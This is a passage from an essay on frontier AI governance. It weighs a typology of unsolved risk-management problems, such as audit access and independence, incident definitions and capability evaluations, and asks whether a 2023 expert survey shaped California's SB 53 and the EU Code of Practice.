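When a practice with 98% support remains rare or superficial, companies may be neglecting it, or experts may not know how to do it well. Ziosi and colleagues offer a way to tell which. They reviewed each stage of risk management and sorted the unsolved problems into three types: those that lack a scientific or technical consensus, those that arise because frontier AI does not fit established risk management, and those that remain because organisations have not adopted what experts already agree on.

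Of the 39 problems in the report, 8 are of the first type, 19 of the second and 12 of the third. Ziosi and colleagues warn that their list is illustrative, so these numbers do not measure how much of the overall difficulty each cause accounts for. The individual entries are more informative, and several concern the practices in the 2023 survey.

| Practice | Unsolved problem | Type |
|---|---|---|
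| Capability evaluations | Keeping tests valid and reproducible as models improve | Lack of consensus |
| Third-party audits | Giving assessors enough access without exposing secrets | Lack of consensus |
| Third-party audits | Making assessors genuinely independent | Implementation |
| Internal deployment | Governing internal decisions and making them transparent | Implementation |
| Incident reporting | Defining incidents consistently and linking reports to corrective action | Implementation |
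| Risk assessment | Tying the limits of acceptable risk to actual harm | Poor fit with established risk management |

Audits fall under two types, which helps to explain their slow progress. Nobody has settled how much an assessor needs to see. Studies cited by Ziosi and colleagues suggest that testers who see only a model's outputs miss some of its risks, but deeper access could expose the developer's secrets. The problem of independence is easier to solve. A developer often chooses and pays the assessor, and may be able to stop the assessor from publishing bad results. Proposed remedies include pooled funding, a regulator's list of auditors with rotating assignments, and a legal right to publish critical findings.

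The classification is less convincing for incident reporting. Ziosi and colleagues classify it under implementation, but they also say that a key challenge is the lack of a shared definition of a reportable incident. California's definition is narrow, while the 2023 survey used a much wider one that included near misses. This suggests that people still disagree about what to report, in addition to failing to report it.

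Lawmakers can require companies to assess models before internal use, or forbid them from vetoing an auditor's findings, because these changes mainly need enforcement. Requiring a "valid" capability evaluation achieves less while specialists disagree about what makes one valid.

### Whether the survey had any influence

Lawmakers who adopted a practice after the 2023 survey did not necessarily do so because of it. Schuett and colleagues took many of their statements from what labs were already doing or planning, so some of the practices would probably have spread anyway. California's law also had its own political history. After vetoing SB 1047, the governor convened a group of experts to draw up a policy framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The law's findings commend that group's principles.

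The 2023 survey has a more direct link to the EU Code through Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the survey and was a vice-chair of one of the working groups that drafted the Code's safety chapter. But Anderljung would have known about audits and capability evaluations without the survey, and the drafters also took account of comments from companies, civil society and other experts. The same small community produced much of the research, answered the surveys and advised the governments, so its ideas could have reached the law by several routes.

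Notification overtook audits in adoption despite having much less support, which is weak evidence that the survey did not strongly influence which practices were adopted. But eight practices are too few to settle the question, and a survey could have helped a practice that still fell short for other reasons. Better evidence would be a drafting record that cites the survey as a reason for including a requirement, or a requirement that entered a draft only after its drafters had seen the results.
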